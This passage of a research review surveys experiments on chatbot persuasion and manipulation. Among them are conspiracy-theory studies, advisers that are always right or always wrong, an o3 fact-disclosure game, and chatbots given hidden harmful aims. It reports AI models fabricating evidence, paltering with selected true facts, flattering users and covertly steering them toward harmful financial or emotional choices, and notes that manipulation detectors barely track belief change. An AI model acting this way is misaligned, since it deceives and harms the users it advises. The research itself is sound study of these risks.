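The accuracy instruction reduced the effect of the model's arguments for the theories by about two-thirds but had no detectable effect on its arguments against them. In about 15% of the conversations where the model should have supported a theory, it failed to, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did comply, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. Among conversations in which the model complied, or would have complied, with an instruction to support the theory, the remaining truth advantage was 3.1 points (interval 0.1 to 6.1).

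So a truth advantage appeared once the model could no longer lie freely. We would expect this if participants were weighing what they were told, because the true facts in favour of a false theory are usually weaker than the facts one could invent. The evidence is only suggestive, because Costello and colleagues recruited these participants separately from those in the earlier experiments and did not preregister the analysis. An instruction to be accurate may also make a model's arguments sound less confident.

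Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to mislead. A model can stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or place two true claims side by side to imply a false conclusion.

### Believing and sharing

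In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it, though nobody published a post. After a chatbot had argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2. Arguing for a theory had much less effect. With Claude, which had the largest effect, the proportion willing to share a supporting post rose by 8.8 points, which could be due to chance.

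Beliefs had moved about equally far in both directions, so something else must explain the difference in sharing. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful with claims they might have to answer for. If so, participants still had some doubt that the slider did not record. But not publishing a post about chemtrails is also socially safer than publishing one, however sure the person is, and the experiment can't separate caution about the truth from caution about reputation.

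### The problem of the baseline

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, but *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on ordinary questions. Participants took a quiz with two possible answers to each question and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who earned money for persuading them. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

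People who took the quiz alone were right 70% of the time. When Claude argued for the right answer, people gave it 82% of the time, so accuracy was 12 percentage points higher. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people gave that answer 45% of the time, so accuracy was 15 points lower, at 55%. The gap between 82% and 45% therefore doesn't show that Claude was more persuasive when it was truthful.

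Even that comparison depends on the scale. Only 30% of answers were wrong to begin with, so there was less room to improve than to get worse. Odds, the scale that Bayes' rule uses, allow for this:

right answer: 70:30 → 82:18, or 2.4 → 4.7

wrong answer: 30:70 → 45:55, or 0.42 → 0.81

Claude roughly doubled the odds that people would choose the answer it argued for, with almost no difference between true and false answers. People agreed with it much more often when it argued for the true answer, but a study that reports only this agreement mostly measures what people already knew. Measured in percentage points, Claude's arguments raised agreement slightly less for true answers than for false ones.

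### Advisers who are always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by concentrating on questions where the adviser disagrees with the participant. In four experiments, participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were the same size. They chose between two answers and said how confident they were, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first four discussions, the adviser built up a record by always arguing for the right answer, if it was a helpful adviser, or always for the wrong one, if it was unhelpful. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

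The adviser's task was hardest in the third experiment, which had 420 students. For the fifth question, Jones and colleagues picked the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Instead of conversations, some participants got only one-line hints stating the adviser's answer. The table shows how many people gave up their correct answer.

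| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When participants got feedback, they learned which adviser to trust. Without feedback, the adviser who had been wrong every time was 10 points more persuasive than the one who had been right, though that difference could be chance. The second experiment also gave no feedback, and it used questions that participants were unsure about. The unhelpful adviser persuaded them 89% of the time and the helpful one 90%.

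The 67% figure is the most alarming in the table, but it is also the easiest to defend as the result of good reasoning. By the fifth question, these participants had learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong and that the adviser had been right all four times. Someone in that position should probably defer to the adviser, although in this case the adviser's record misled the participants.

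The 48% is harder to excuse. During the first four conversations, participants without feedback had accepted 48% of opposing answers that were false and 81% of those that were true. They were noticing some difference, yet they did not become more suspicious of an adviser who kept being wrong. Liu and colleagues, whose participants had money at stake, did see some learning of this sort. Agreement with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while agreement with its right answers held roughly steady.

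To test whether an AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which an AI adviser disagreed with the participant and the participant could not tell from its record whether it was right. The adviser persuaded participants 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. In the fitted model, this gap grew with participants' initial confidence, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to 17 points at 90%. Nearly all of this difference came from people who were right to begin with, who were harder to persuade when they were more confident. Confidence made much less difference among people who were wrong.

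This may explain why Costello and colleagues found that, when the model was free to lie, it was on average no more persuasive arguing for true claims than for false ones. They chose people who were unsure, and who may not have known enough to catch a false argument.

Hints toward true answers were no more persuasive than hints toward false ones, even when people were confident. In the third experiment, without feedback, people changed their answer after 25% of true hints and 32% of false ones. If true answers were more plausible once someone pointed them out, true hints should also have been more persuasive. People seem to have needed to see the adviser's reasons before they could find fault with them. This is some of the best evidence in these studies that people respond to the content of an argument, although the analysis was exploratory.

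The speaker also matters. In the fourth experiment, human advisers won 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 won 78% and 63% of the time, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Humans did worst, winning 26% of the time, when they had to argue for a false answer after giving the right one themselves. Part of humans' advantage when arguing for the truth may therefore come from the awkwardness of lying rather than from listeners' good judgement. Across the four experiments, AI advisers gave up a false position mid-conversation in 8% of the cases where they argued for one, but gave up a true position only once in 1,467 conversations. Jones and colleagues add that the true answer was also the one the model would normally have given, so the true answer's advantage might depend on its being the model's usual answer rather than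 on its being true.

### What a missing truth advantage shows

Inferring from a lack of truth advantage that something other than reasons moved people assumes that the better reasons reached them. Suppose the traffic charges do not work, and there are ten studies of them like the one above. About three of the ten will come out favourable by chance. If Maya saw all ten, her belief would fall from 40% to about 10%. If a chatbot shows her only the three favourable ones, and she takes them for a fair sample, her odds double three times and her belief rises to 84%. If the charges did work and the conversation had time for only three studies, she would also see three favourable ones and reach 84%. The truth advantage would be zero, even though every result was real and Maya applied Bayes' rule correctly to each one. Her only mistake was to overlook the selection, which she may have had no way of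 knowing about.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) simulates this on a larger scale. In the model, policy makers update their beliefs on results from scientists, while a propagandist passes on only the real results that happen to favour the worse theory. The policy makers' beliefs are highly accurate under a wide range of conditions when there is no propagandist, but can be as wrong as possible when there is one.

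People can be sensitive to the quality of an argument and still be no better at accepting the truth. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 Americans rate statements before and after an AI system labelled them true or false. About half of the participants also saw an explanation for each label, written by GPT-3, a much older model. On news headlines, deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though honest explanations often confirm what people already think, which leaves less to change. Deceptive explanations for false headlines worked less well when they were logically invalid, meaning that the conclusion would not follow even if the explanation were true. Readers could notice a bad inference, but a false premise was much harder for them to notice because that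 requires knowledge from outside the argument.

A truth advantage does not show that persuasion is rational either, because a chatbot can argue for a true conclusion by manipulative means. When GPT-4o without safeguards argued against the conspiracy theories, 11.8% of its claims were false. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended the truth. One adviser supported a correct answer by saying that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. On the trickery account, giving people false beliefs like these is manipulation even if the main conclusion is right.

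Some of what persuaded people may also have been unrelated to evidence. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that AI advisers who flattered the participant in their first message were more likely to succeed, whether or not they were arguing for the truth. The flattery was not randomly assigned, so the advisers may have flattered people because they already seemed receptive. If flattery does persuade people, comparing true with false claims would not detect it, because an effect that helps both sides equally does not change the difference between them.

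For the same reason, the design does not test Klenk's indifference account. On a strict reading of that account, a chatbot instructed to persuade is equally manipulative whether it argues for a true claim or a false one.

Many political questions can't be used in these experiments because their answers depend on people's values and can't be scored as true or false. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* points out that many important factual claims are disputed as well. Researchers can still check the individual claims in a political argument, but this may tell them little about whether the argument is misleading, since people can palter, or mislead with a one-sided case made entirely of true statements.

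### Correction as a separate test

Every participant the chatbot had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving. They read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked with a new instance of GPT-4o, which was given the earlier conversation and rebutted its false claims. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the chatbot supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

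The averages showed the same pattern. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points and left it 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points and left it 3.2 points below the start.

This is a separate test because it checks whether a belief survives once the person learns how it came about. It should appeal to anyone who thinks that manipulation depends on hidden influence. Maya could learn that her chatbot had instructions to argue for the charge and still cite the traffic figures, while Tom would have nothing left to cite once he learned that the midnight deadline was invented. Correction also brings people a little closer to the better-informed conditions in Tarsney's account, though a short talk with a second chatbot is much less than studying all the evidence.

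The reversal suggests that the damage can be repaired, but it is weaker evidence about how the damage was done. A rational person who learns that some evidence was fabricated should stop relying on it, so a belief formed by careful reasoning from lies would collapse too. It would have been more suspicious if belief had stayed high, because that would suggest that people kept a conclusion after losing their reasons for it, unless the accurate claims they had also heard were enough to support it.

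People ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start, though removing worthless evidence should only have returned them to their starting point. The rebuttals may have added evidence against the theory, or people may have reasoned that a theory which needs lies to support it is probably false. They had also just confirmed that the AI had probably misled them, so they could easily guess what answer the researchers expected next.

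In the first experiment, people whose chatbot argued against the claim from the beginning ended 12.1 points below their starting level, about 6 points lower than those who were misled and then corrected. The lies may have had a lasting effect, or the correction may have been narrower because it dealt only with what the first chatbot had said.

The fourth experiment provides a better comparison because both groups had the corrective conversation. That conversation reversed the effect of arguing for the theories and preserved the effect of arguing against them, so beliefs did not fall just because a second chatbot reviewed the first one's claims. But a conversation that rebuts false claims will naturally do more to reverse persuasion toward false beliefs. It would leave a true belief in place even if the person had acquired it through flattery or pressure.

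A more direct test for manipulation would have to separate the disclosure from the rebuttal, by telling one group only what instructions the chatbot had and giving another only the corrected facts. Two of the experiments described earlier tried disclosure alone, but before the conversation. Disclosure halved the chatbot's effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study and made no detectable difference in *Just the facts*. An advance warning lets people discount each claim as they hear it. Disclosing the instructions afterwards would test whether people can still discount the claims once they have changed their minds.

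## Experiments that compare people with a perfectly rational listener

Comparing true with false claims tests people's reasoning only indirectly, because selectively chosen evidence can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. A more direct test is to compare people's conclusions with a *rational benchmark*, a calculation of what an ideally rational listener would have concluded from the same information. If a person reaches a different conclusion, something other than that information may have influenced them, possibly manipulation.

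Bayes' rule provides such a benchmark for a single factual claim, but a real policy conversation contains many claims of uncertain strength, and the right conclusion also depends on what the listener values. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing policies with so few relevant facts that a simple program can work out the best choice. They tested whether LLMs can find out what someone believes and wants and then plan how to influence them, an ability they call planning theory of mind. They did not aim to measure manipulation, but their design shows what a rational benchmark can and cannot reveal about it.

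### A game with three proposals

In the game, a persuader tries to get another player, the target, to choose one of three proposals. In one version, the proposals concern AI policy, and each one raises, lowers or does not affect each of three attributes: the safety and control of LLMs, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, while the target is missing four. The persuader can send eight messages of up to 300 characters each to supply some or all of the missing facts.

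The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute, which counts as +1, −1 or 0. Raising an attribute also counts as +1 and lowering it as −1. The target's score for a proposal is then:

score = sum over the three attributes of (target's value × proposal's effect)

An effect that the target doesn't know about counts as 0, and a rational target chooses the proposal with the highest score.

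In the researchers' example, the persuader wants proposal A, while the target likes all three attributes and initially prefers C. The target does not know that A speeds up development, that C reduces safety, or that B both speeds up development and increases trust. For the example to work, C must start exactly one point ahead of the other two, so the table gives it a score of 1 and the others 0.

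| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the five facts it started with | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A speeds up development and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B speeds up development and increases trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader therefore has to disclose two facts and withhold two others. Moore and colleagues built all their games this way, so a target who knew everything would never choose the proposal the persuader wants.

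A persuader who disclosed facts at random would rarely succeed. With n random draws from the nine facts, allowing repeats, the chance of success is:

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of never drawing either of the two harmful facts. The bracketed term is the chance of drawing both helpful facts when every draw comes from the other seven. Their product peaks at 7.5%, with six draws.

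In the first experiment, the target was a bot that used GPT-4o to identify the facts and questions in each message, and a fixed rule to choose the proposal. The bot told persuaders what it knew and liked only if they asked. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) had introduced the game a year earlier in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* They called this bot "naively rational" because it accepted every disclosure as true and inferred nothing from what the persuader left out. Persuaders could not give it false information about the proposals, and flattery and urgency had no effect on it.

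### What happened when people replaced the bot

The AI persuader was the April 2025 version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before it replies. In some games it could see the target's values and what the target already knew, while in the others it had to ask. It played about 200 games against the bot in each condition, and the researchers compared its results with those of 124 people who had played about 400 games for the 2025 study.

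In the second experiment, people played the target. The researchers gave them the same kind of partial information and a set of values to act on, and paid them a dollar each time they made the best choice. In the third experiment, the targets used their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. For both experiments, the researchers worked out from each transcript which proposal the bot would have chosen after the same disclosures.

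| Target | Could the persuader see the target's values? | o3 succeeded | Bot would have agreed | Human persuaders succeeded | Bot would have agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | No | 6% | 6% | 29% | 29% |
| Bot | Yes | 65% | 65% | 22% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | No | 51% | 2% | 34% | 2% |
| People with assigned values | Yes | 66% | 17% | 35% | 0% |
| People with their own values | Both conditions combined | 66% | 12% | 45% | 4% |

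o3 did no better than chance against the bot when it had to ask about the bot's values. It disclosed an average of 5.3 facts per game and asked 4.7 questions, while human persuaders disclosed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. When o3 could see the bot's values, it was much better than people at picking the right facts. Evidently it could work out what to disclose, but seldom found out what it needed to know when it had to ask.

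Newer models may not have this weakness. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six models to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants. The task involved no conversation, so it does not show that GPT-5 would ask the right questions in Moore and colleagues' game.

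In the second experiment, o3 won about half of its games against human targets when it could not see their values, even though it asked only 0.4 questions per game. One reason is that people volunteered information about what they knew and wanted. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because if o3 had used this information to pick the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the bot as well.

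In the third experiment, o3 succeeded in 43% of games when it could not see people's values and 94% (17 of 18) when it could. Human persuaders succeeded in 37% and 54%, respectively. After exclusions, the second experiment had 184 games, 78 with o3, and the third had 146, only 41 with o3.

Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the target did not initially choose the proposal that best fitted their values. This removed 182 of the 366 completed games in the second experiment and 224 of 370 in the third. In the third experiment, it removed about three quarters of o3's games but only half of the human persuaders', so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed. When the researchers put the excluded games back, o3 still did better than human persuaders when the persuader could see the target's values. However, o3's apparent benefit from seeing those values in the third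 experiment was no longer statistically significant.

### Why the gap does not measure manipulation

Although o3 persuaded people in 51% of games and would have persuaded the bot in 2%, this 49-point gap does not show that o3 manipulated people in 49% of games. In the second experiment, people did no worse than the bot, judged by the values they had been assigned. They made the same choice as the bot in 61% of games and a different choice with an equal score in another 20%. In the remaining 19%, their choice was better than the bot's when all nine facts were counted.

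A person can do better than the perfectly rational bot because the bot is rational only about the facts it has. Suppose the persuader in the example discloses only that A speeds up development. A and C are now tied at 1, and the bot breaks ties by keeping its earlier preference, so it stays with C. A person might switch to A to be agreeable, or because the persuader seems keen on it, and on the known facts they lose nothing by switching. With all nine facts, A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, so the switch was a good one. It still adds to the gap measured in the game, because the person agreed and the bot would not have.

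This rule about ties always works against the persuader, and the researchers did not ask human targets to follow it. A bot that settled ties in the persuader's favour would have agreed more often, and the gap would have been smaller even if nobody had behaved differently.

In the third experiment, the benchmark was uncertain. The survey used a five-point scale to ask people whether they wanted more or less of each attribute, but the researchers reduced the answers to three values. Someone who wanted development to speed up a lot and safety to increase a little therefore counted as wanting both equally. If that person then chose a fast but less safe proposal, they might have been following their own priorities more closely than the bot could.

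People's values can also change during a conversation. Moore and colleagues think this probably explains part of the gap, and they mention a conversation in which o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. Such an argument can be a fair reason to care less about controls or it can be a trick, but either way it would have no effect on the bot, because the bot's values are fixed. Repeating the survey after the conversation would at least show whether people's values had changed.

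Half of the completed games in the second experiment, and three fifths in the third, were excluded because the targets failed the test of rational choice before the persuader wrote anything. Some targets may have misunderstood the task, and in the third experiment the survey may have missed something they cared about. If people differ from the benchmark this often when nobody has tried to influence them, a later difference is weak evidence that the persuader caused it.

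None of this rules out manipulation by o3. Some of its published conversations contain details that appear nowhere in the game. In one about ocean energy, it claimed to have studied the "full impact notes" and persuaded the target after saying that the turbines in its preferred proposal would raise local biodiversity by more than 20% and pay a 2% royalty into town budgets. In another successful conversation, about school lunches, it warned that a rival proposal would waste 15–20% of the food.

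The bot would have ignored these fabrications because it registers only the nine facts. A person could reasonably treat them as evidence and be tricked. The gap includes both such cases and the harmless ties, and we can't tell how common either is from a handful of published conversations.

Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 won people over partly by flooding them with information, which would fit the volume explanation for the results of the *Levers* experiments, but their data give this little support. When they controlled for the persuader and message length, the number of facts disclosed did not predict success in either experiment with people. In the second experiment, longer messages were associated with less success. However, the samples are small, and the count of facts leaves out any details that o3 invented. It may also miss some real disclosures, since GPT-4o did the counting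 and a human check found that it had missed 8 of 34.

### Steering a listener who makes no mistakes

When o3 could see the bot's values, it got the bot to choose the proposal o3 preferred in 65% of games. In each of those games, the bot received relevant information, weighed each fact correctly and chose the proposal with the highest score. But it would have chosen a different proposal if it had known all nine facts.

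In these games, the persuader deliberately withheld the facts that mattered most. A researcher using the rational benchmark would still find no departure from reason and might conclude that the persuasion was fair. But the benchmark tests only whether the listener responded to reasons, so a listener can meet it even when the speaker was dishonest.

Withholding facts did not necessarily leave the target worse off than before. In the example, the target originally chose C. A is better for it than C, but B would have been better still. Under Tarsney's test of informed endorsement, this would therefore not be manipulation. Someone who thinks an adviser should mention the best option could still object.

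The bot was arguably too trusting to be a good model of rationality, because a shrewder listener would notice that the persuader never mentioned B's effect on trust and would ask about it. But many people are not that shrewd either. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people with private information disclosed only what was favourable. Without repeated feedback, many recipients were not sceptical enough about what had been withheld.

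A rational listener who fully knows the speaker's strategy can still be steered toward the decision the speaker wants. The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow showed this in 2011 with the example of a prosecutor and a judge, in their theory of Bayesian persuasion. Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor instead orders a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and openly reports how the test works and what it finds. Half of the 60 flagged defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The prosecutor has doubled the number of convictions without lying or hiding a result, and the judge's beliefs follow Bayes' rule.

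Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, found something similar when they simulated conversations with a flattering chatbot. In each of 100 rounds, a simulated user says which of two answers they lean towards. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a flattering one picks whichever best supports the user's latest opinion. The user then revises their belief by Bayes' rule. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each setting and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the wrong answer.

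This outcome became rarer, but did not disappear, when the chatbot could use only true evidence. The same was true when users knew that the chatbot might be flattering them and estimated from its replies how often it did so. Even with both safeguards, a chatbot that chose at least a fifth of its replies to please users left them badly wrong more often than an impartial one did. Selected true evidence misled these wary users more than invented evidence did, probably because selection is harder to detect. The simulation gave the chatbot no particular answer to promote, so selective evidence can mislead people even when the chatbot has no persuasive aim.

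*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that this also happens outside simulations. In it, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, and a chatbot supplied a new sequence after each guess. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. One chatbot was told to supply sequences that followed the real rule and also fitted the participant's guess, so someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12. Only 8.4% of these participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. Participants who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, with no instructions about which sequences to supply, did no better than those with the confirming chatbot, at 5.9%.

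Sequences like 8-10-12 are accurate examples of the rule, but the chatbot chose them because they agreed with the participant. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that if examples come from a person's own hypothesis in this way, and the person takes them for independent evidence, then on average:

belief in a hypothesis after the example = belief in it before the example

A group of rational people would therefore get no closer to the truth on average, although each would tend to grow more confident in whatever they had guessed.

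### Adding a full-information comparison

Moore and colleagues compared people's choices with what a rational listener would have chosen on the disclosed facts. To detect harm from selective disclosure, a researcher also needs to know what a rational listener would have chosen with all the facts. If we score every choice using all nine facts, the person's total loss has two parts:

total loss = loss from selection + loss from misjudgement

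loss from selection = score of the best proposal − score of the bot's choice

loss from misjudgement = score of the bot's choice − score of the person's choice

Here the bot chooses using only the disclosed facts. Suppose the persuader in the example discloses the two helpful facts, and both the bot and the person choose A, which is worth 1. The best proposal, B, is worth 2, so the person loses 1 point from selection and nothing from misjudgement. Now suppose the persuader discloses only A's effect on speed. The bot stays with C, which is worth 0, but the person still chooses A. The loss from selection is then 2, and the loss from misjudgement is −1 because the person's choice is worth 1 point more than the bot's.

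The published results of the second experiment concern misjudgement and show that people lost nothing from it compared with the bot. Moore and colleagues could also calculate the loss from selection, since they know all nine facts in every game. That loss was probably common. Targets played 2.7 games on average and earned a dollar for each optimal choice, yet their average bonus was nine cents. Because targets agreed with the bot in most games, "optimal" presumably meant the best choice given all the facts.

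The experiment would also benefit from a control group that receives all nine facts without talking to a persuader, since people make mistakes even with complete information.

Recording the target's choice after every message would help show which messages influenced it. If someone switched to A just after a message that disclosed nothing, the disclosed facts could not explain the timing. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that asks people for their opinion after each of the persuader's messages. In 84 conversations, about half of the participants hardly moved, while the others moved a lot early on and then partly drifted back. The researchers also built a simulated listener that revises its beliefs with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. They designed it to resemble people,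 and some versions respond mainly to emotion or authority, so it is not a rational benchmark even though it is Bayesian.

### Questions on which people's values differ

The game has a full-information answer because the experimenters made up all nine facts and, in the first two experiments, the values too. For a real proposal, such as the charge for entering the city centre, there is no complete list of relevant facts, and people disagree about which facts are relevant. A shopkeeper may care most about last year's takings, and a parent about the air outside a school. A researcher who wrote the list alone could build one side's priorities into the benchmark and then classify everyone on the other side as misled.

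Supporters and opponents of the charge would make a better list together, with each side able to add any accurate fact it considers important. Each set of values would also need its own benchmark. The survey in the third experiment was a step in this direction, but researchers would have to ask how much people care about each consideration relative to the others, and ask again later to see whether the answers are stable.

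Even then, a program could calculate the right answer only for the factual parts of the question. For the overall judgement, researchers could adapt Tarsney's test by having people study the agreed list after talking with the chatbot, while a control group studies only the list. If people's support for the charge fell after they read what the chatbot had left out, selective disclosure would be a plausible cause of their earlier support. If they still supported it more than the control group did, the chatbot might have changed their values, or they might have been defending a choice they had already made. Researchers could not calculate whether a change in values was an improvement, because the answer depends on whether they judge it by people's values before the conversation or after it.

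## Experiments in which the chatbot has a hidden aim

A rational benchmark tests what people conclude from the information they receive, whatever they believe about who supplied it and why. If manipulation has to be hidden, as Susser and colleagues argue, those beliefs matter too. Maya, for instance, might trust her traffic figures less if she learned that a toll camera maker had paid for the chatbot. Several research groups have therefore given a chatbot a *hidden aim*, a goal they conceal from the person it talks to.

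What such an experiment shows depends on the comparison:

effect of having the aim = average shift with a hidden aim − average shift with no aim

effect of hiding the aim = average shift with a hidden aim − average shift with the same aim disclosed

Two of the main experiments compared a chatbot that had a hidden aim only with one that had no aim. This comparison can't show whether hiding the aim makes the chatbot more persuasive, because the two chatbots also say different things. A chatbot that secretly promotes toll cameras, for example, might persuade people just as well if it named its sponsor.

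### Everyday advice with a hidden incentive

For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen and colleagues had 1,035 American and British adults ask GPT-4o for practical advice. The study is also known as PUPPET, the name of its classification of manipulative tactics. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and filled in a questionnaire about their personality and values. They rated a statement related to their question from 0 to 100, both before and after 5 to 10 exchanges with the chatbot. For investing, the statement was that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial.

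In four of the six conditions, the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or prosocial. The harmful aims included making users emotionally dependent on AI, extracting personal data and getting people to spend money. Each had a prosocial counterpart, such as encouraging users to seek support offline or pointing out cheaper alternatives. In half of the conditions, the chatbot used the questionnaire to tailor its advice.

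| Hidden aim | Average shift without personalisation (points) | Average shift with personalisation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Prosocial | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| None | 3.5 | −0.5 |

In the first two rows, a positive number means people moved toward the chatbot's aim. Neither prosocial shift was distinguishable from zero. Personalisation made no detectable difference, much as in the *Levers* experiments.

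The prosocial aims were just as hidden as the harmful ones, so secrecy can't explain the 11–12 point gap between them. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prosocial chatbots were pushing people towards what they already believed, which left little room for change. The prosocial instructions may also have involved less persuasion. On matters of opinion, the harmful version steered users towards one worldview, while the prosocial version presented several perspectives, which wouldn't necessarily move everyone the same way.

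The researchers also report that people moved 5.83 points on average when the chatbot had a hidden aim and 1.44 when it had none, but the four hidden-aim averages in the table have a mean of only about 4.2. The 5.83 figure fits if the prosocial shifts were entered with the opposite sign, in which case it would measure movement towards the statements rather than towards the chatbot's aims. The difference between the harmful aims (roughly 10 points) and no aim (roughly 1 point) does not depend on this.

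Coming to agree more with one of these statements is not always a mistake. For example, one statement was that AI tools in education can be beneficial for learning. Someone who agreed with it more after the conversation may have moved closer to what they would believe after studying the evidence. If so, Tarsney would not call the influence deceptive.

Shen and colleagues also used GPT-4o to apply four existing methods of detecting manipulation or rating persuasion to every transcript. The scores were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved. The size of the shift had a correlation of −0.02 with the presence of any unethical persuasion strategy, and the same correlation with the output of a detector built to find mental manipulation. Only a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was correlated reliably with the shift, and that correlation, 0.14, accounted for about 2%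 of the variation.

This result counts against using tactics as a stand-in for opinion change, but the test was hard for the detectors because the researchers used the size of each shift and ignored its direction. Someone who reacted against a pushy chatbot and moved 20 points away from its aim counted the same as someone who moved 20 points towards it.

Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to read a transcript and predict the person's final rating. The correlations between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. But these models also saw the person's first rating, which by itself helps predict the change, since someone who starts at 95 has almost no room to move up.

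### Harmful choices about money and emotions

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues studied people's choices instead of their agreement with a statement. They gave 233 participants three hypothetical scenarios, either about money or about emotional problems such as a conflict with someone. Each scenario had four options. The researchers considered one best and the other three harmful. The harmful financial options were products that did not exist, were excessive, or would make the buyer dependent on them. The harmful emotional options were withdrawing, venting or blaming oneself.

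Participants rated the options before and after talking with one of three chatbots. The first had instructions to serve the user's interests. The second had instructions to steer the user covertly towards a harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a list of established psychological tactics.

| Chatbot | Switched to a harmful option (money / emotions) | Switched to the best option (money / emotions) |
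|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% / 12.8% | 31.7% / 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% / 42.3% | 5.3% / 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% / 41.5% | 4.4% / 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the helpful chatbot, which would narrow the gap but not close it.)

The list of tactics had no detectable effect on these choices, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that hidden objectives alone are enough to cause harm. They are right that the chatbot did not need to be taught psychology. But no chatbot in the experiment openly promoted a harmful option, so the results do not show that secrecy contributed to the harm. A chatbot recommending a product that does not exist also has to mislead the user about the product, so it would be manipulative on the trickery account even if it announced its aim.

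The comparison with the helpful chatbot also overstates the harm. That chatbot led many people to the best option, so the difference between the groups includes its benefit as well as the harm done by the other chatbot. A group that decided without a chatbot would have separated the two effects.

### Hidden aims that help people, and declared interests

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, included such a group and set a problem with a provably right answer. Participants decided how much of a regular income to pay into a fund that tracked an invented share index. They then chose between two providers. Provider A charged 2 units of experimental currency for each payment and took 9% at the end, while provider B charged 6 units and took 3%:

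final value = (payment − charge per payment) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

The index grows equally for both providers, so growth can't affect which one is better. Before growth, someone who pays in 45 units keeps 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 with A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 with B. B is better for payments of 67 units or more. Everyone who wants more money has reason to choose the same provider, whatever their attitude to risk, which avoids the disagreements over values that complicate political questions.

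A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini then advised the participants. The researchers had told it to promote one provider, picked at random, without telling participants. The share of people who chose the better provider was 64% without advice, 87% when the chatbot promoted that provider, and 34% when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot multiplied the odds of choosing the provider it promoted by 3.9 when that provider was better and by 3.3 when it was worse.

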